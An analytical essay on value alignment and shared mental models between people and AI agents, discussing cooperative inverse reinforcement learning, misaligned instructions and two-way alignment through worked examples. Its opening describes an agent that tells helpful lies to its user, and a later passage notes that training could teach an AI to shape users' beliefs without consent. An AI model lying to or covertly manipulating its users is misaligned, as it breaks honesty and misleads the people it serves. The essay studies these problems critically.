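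The lying robot is aligned if alignment means maximising the score the team agreed on, but misaligned if alignment covers everything its teammates value and they value not being lied to, which the score left out. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the issue "more than just a value alignment problem", because an engineer could deliberately produce such lies with a precisely defined team goal.

Helpful lies also damage the shared model. Suppose the agent tells the manager that the museum is full, because it predicts that she would otherwise waste a day comparing it with the hall. The lie saves her a day, but next year she may not consider the museum at all.

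### Learning what the person wants

One way to avoid giving an AI the wrong objective is to have it learn the objective from the person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defines the alignment problem this way.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" identifies two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers what she is trying to achieve. First, a robot that watches a person make coffee every morning might adopt her objective as its own and start to want coffee. Second, making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would also show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the hot plate.

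The theory therefore treats the situation as a game for two players who receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$. Here $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the actions of the human and the robot, and $\theta$ describes what the human wants, which only she knows. The robot begins with a probability for each possible value of $\theta$ and updates these probabilities as it watches her. It always tries to maximise her reward, whatever that turns out to be, so they both benefit when she teaches it what she wants.

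In their example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta=0.49$, so she slightly prefers staples.

| What she makes | Value of her items | What the robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
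| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

If she were alone, she would make two staples. With the robot watching, she does better to make one of each. That is worth 0.02 less to her, but it shows the robot that she values them about equally. Teaching the robot this way is worthwhile when its total of 51 exceeds both $92(1-\theta)$, the total from making only staples, and $92\theta$, the total from making only paperclips. This holds for $\theta$ between $41/92$ and $51/92$, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

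Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid. It learned the human's objective better from demonstrations designed to teach than from efficient ones. The teaching worked best when the robot assumed the human was fairly rational but not perfect. The robot learned nothing if it assumed her behaviour was random, and if it assumed she was perfect, too many objectives could explain the same path.

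This teaching depends on what the human knows about the robot. She makes one of each because she knows what it can produce and how it will interpret her choice. Suppose the robot instead took one of each to mean that she didn't care, and made 90 paperclips. Her total would be $1+90\times0.49=45.1$, which is lower than if she hadn't tried to teach. In the notation used earlier, the theory needs an accurate $M^R_h$, the person's model of the AI, but doesn't explain how she gets one.

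Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise this gap. Their solution is the best that the human and the robot could do if they coordinated perfectly in advance, and they leave to future research the question of how two independent parties could reach it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) makes the calculations exponentially easier by using the fact that the human in the game is a "full information agent". It also relaxes the assumption that the human is rational, but irrational choices are a different problem from false beliefs, because a person can choose carefully and still have a wrong model of the robot.

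The robot scout experiment supports the view that a person's understanding matters here, because the scouts learned the commander's priorities better when they explained their proposals to her.

### How a wrong model produces a wrong instruction

Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that false beliefs about the AI are a basic cause of misalignment. Other researchers have mostly blamed the difficulty of writing objectives down, especially as numerical rewards. To show that this is only part of the problem, Mechergui and Sreedharan consider a setting where the objective is a simple list of facts that should be true at the end, the result of every action is certain, and the user can recognise an outcome she wants. Instructions still go wrong in this setting because people choose them based on what they think the AI will do.

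In one example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The quickest plan is to use the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The user wanted good leaves, but perhaps she forgot to say so, or it never occurred to her that the robot might use the poor ones.

Let $G^H$ be the goal she states and $G^*$ the goal she really has, each a set of facts. $T(\pi,I^R,D^R)$ is the state that results if the robot carries out plan $\pi$, given the actual starting situation $I^R$ and its actual abilities $D^R$. The stated goal is misaligned if at least one plan $\pi$ exists for which

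$$T(\pi,I^R,D^R)\supseteq G^H\quad\text{but}\quad T(\pi,I^R,D^R)\not\supseteq G^*.$$

The robot could do everything she said and still not give her what she wanted. On this definition, misalignment depends on the robot and its surroundings as well as on the instruction. For example, "Make tea" is an adequate instruction in a kitchen that contains only good leaves.

The conference could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the manager thinks the agent can book only from the company's list of approved venues, all of which have step-free entrances. She writes "book the cheapest place for 200 people". But the agent can search the whole web, and it books a loft up two flights of stairs. She has always cared about access, and her instruction would have worked if the agent had been limited to the approved list.

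### Recovering the intended goal

The tea drinker also tells the robot how to do the job. It should fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. She doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. The robot can still use her plan as evidence of what she wants, by working out what the result would be if her beliefs about the robot were true. The tea would be ready, made with good leaves. The ladder would be next to the cupboard, and the robot would have used it. If the plan would satisfy her, everything she wants must be among these facts, but some of them may be only side effects.

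Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm separates the two as follows:

1. If the robot can't achieve even the stated goal, it reports that no plan exists.
2. If it can bring about every fact on the list by some other route, it does so without asking anything.
3. Otherwise it asks about the facts one at a time, starting with those it expects to be most informative. It might ask whether she would mind if it didn't use the ladder.
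4. It stops asking when it finds a plan that achieves her stated goal, everything she has said she wants and everything it hasn't asked about. It also stops if she wants something that it can't achieve, either at all or together with the rest.

The robot can't rely on asking her, "Is tea all you want?" She would probably say yes, because people don't mention what they take for granted, such as that tea should contain water.

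To decide what to ask, the robot estimates how likely she is to want each fact $f$:

$$p(f\in G^*)\propto e^{-\beta\,|C(\pi^H)-C(\hat\pi^*_f)|}.$$

$C(\pi^H)$ is the number of steps in her plan. $C(\hat\pi^*_f)$ is the number in the shortest plan that she believes would achieve both the stated goal and $f$. The factor $\beta$ is how rational the robot takes her to be. Her plan has five steps. If she wanted good leaves, she would need all five, so this fact gets a weight of $e^0=1$. If she only wanted the ladder next to the cupboard, four steps would be enough, because the robot could skip the climb and use the nearest leaves. With $\beta=1$, that fact gets a weight of $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. Using the ladder also requires five steps and gets a weight of 1, so the robot has to ask about it. Once she says that the ladder doesn't matter, the robot can make the tea with good leaves. Over ten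 runs of this example, it asked an average of 4.2 questions.

The researchers also tried the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems. They created the user's false beliefs by randomly deleting conditions and effects from a correct description of the task. In 13 problems, the robot didn't need to ask any questions because it could achieve everything the user expected. The algorithm saved little effort in block-stacking problems, where the lists were short. In one, it asked an average of 6.4 questions out of a possible 7. The tests measured the number of questions and computing time, and involved no real users, who might misunderstand a question or change their minds.

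The method also requires the user's beliefs about the robot as input, which a real agent could only estimate. It assumes that her plan would satisfy her if those beliefs were true. If the robot can't achieve everything she wants, the method reports failure and doesn't propose a compromise. It also infers what she wants without considering whether she should want it, which Mechergui and Sreedharan treat as a separate problem.

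Their argument shows that a failure to share a model can cause a failure of alignment, even when the person knows what she wants and the AI does exactly what she says. But their conclusion that the inability to model the robot correctly "lies at the heart of all value alignment problems" is too strong. The manager who had read the booking company's terms knew exactly what the agent would do, but it still wasn't serving her. A person with a perfect model of an AI can also ask it to do something harmful.

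### Alignment as a two-way process

Some researchers would object to separating shared mental models from value alignment at all. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) base their case for "bidirectional human-AI alignment" in *Position* on a review of more than 400 papers. The term covers the usual effort to align AI with human values, but also "aligning humans with AI", which means helping people and societies understand AI and adapt to it. In their longer 2024 account, Shen and colleagues explicitly include updating a person's mental model of an AI. On this view, much of the work of building a shared mental model is part of value alignment.

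Part of McKinlay and colleagues' argument is that values change, and at different speeds. A care robot may have to change its priorities as it moves from a patient's room to a nurse's office. Someone who used social media for entertainment may decide to protect her mental health, and a system that keeps entertaining her is no longer aligned. Over centuries, societies stop regarding a duel as the proper answer to an insult. An AI that was aligned at its release can become misaligned without any change to its software. They also describe alignment as two-way, because AI systems may change people's values, and recommend checks on both sides.

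Chen and colleagues make a related proposal in mathematical terms. Instead of rewarding single answers, they would reward the whole course of the work:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Bigl[\sum_t r^*(x_t,a^H_t,a^{AI}_t;\tau_{<t})\Bigr].$$

Here $x_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^{AI}_t$ are the person's and the AI's actions, and $\tau_{<t}$ is everything that has happened between them so far. A question that annoys the manager today could score well if it prevents a mistake next week. Chen and colleagues list shared mental models among the things such training might take into account. They argue that an AI's developers can't leave this matter to others, because the AI's behaviour changes what people check and delegate, though they expect some readers to see it as a matter of organising work that has nothing to do with alignment. They also accept that an AI trained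 this way might learn to shape users' beliefs and trust without the users' agreement, and think this makes research on the subject more urgent.

Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, studied misalignment from the user's side. Twelve researchers kept diaries of times when a language model's response didn't fit, then discussed them in workshops. They mostly described unexpected answers and breakdowns in the task or the conversation, and rarely abstract ethical violations. This seems to support the two-way view, since many of these problems sound like mismatched expectations. But participants were asked to record moments when a response "didn't quite fit the situation", so the diaries were bound to contain many such mismatches. Some participants also saw not using the model as a way to respond to misalignment.

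Advocates of the two-way view are right that sharing a mental model and aligning values affect each other. The tea example shows that a false model can make an instruction fail, and the paperclip example shows that a good model can help a person teach. Alignment can also be an ordinary activity, as in the dialogues where health software asked people about their lapses.

Separate names for shared mental models and value alignment are still useful, because a mismatch between a person and an AI can disappear when the AI improves or when the person gets used to it. After a year of bookings without step-free access, the manager may no longer be surprised and may check every entrance herself. Their models are now compatible because she has adapted to the agent. If "alignment" covers both kinds of change, a company could report progress when only its customers had adjusted.

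### People outside the pair

A well-matched pair can also harm other people. Suppose the manager asks the agent to place free holds at ten halls, so that she can take her time deciding, and to release nine of them on the last evening. The agent does exactly what she wants, when she expects it. Other organisers hear that every hall is taken, and nine halls lose bookings. This pair still belongs in the first cell of the table of four cases, where aims and models both match, because the table covers only the manager's aims.

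Much of the theory is also limited to two parties. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has one human and one robot, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups with competing interests only as a possible extension. McKinlay and colleagues found that most papers deal with alignment between just two parties. Arzberger and colleagues similarly complain that tools for adjusting an AI during use tend to be designed for one person at a time.

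Supporters of two-way alignment can reply that their definition of "humans" already includes people who never use the AI. But those people may not know enough to correct the agent, as the manager can whenever it surprises her. Staff at each hall see only that a hold has lapsed, and may not know that an agent placed it or that eight others lapsed the same evening.

It may also be impossible to satisfy everyone. McKinlay and colleagues think some misalignment is tolerable, such as an image generator whose inoffensive pictures some people dislike, but not a system that leads to harsher prison sentences for one group. Somebody has to decide what is tolerable, and the manager and her agent are poorly placed to do that for the halls. A limit of two holds per customer would protect the halls better than any improvement in how well the two understand each other.
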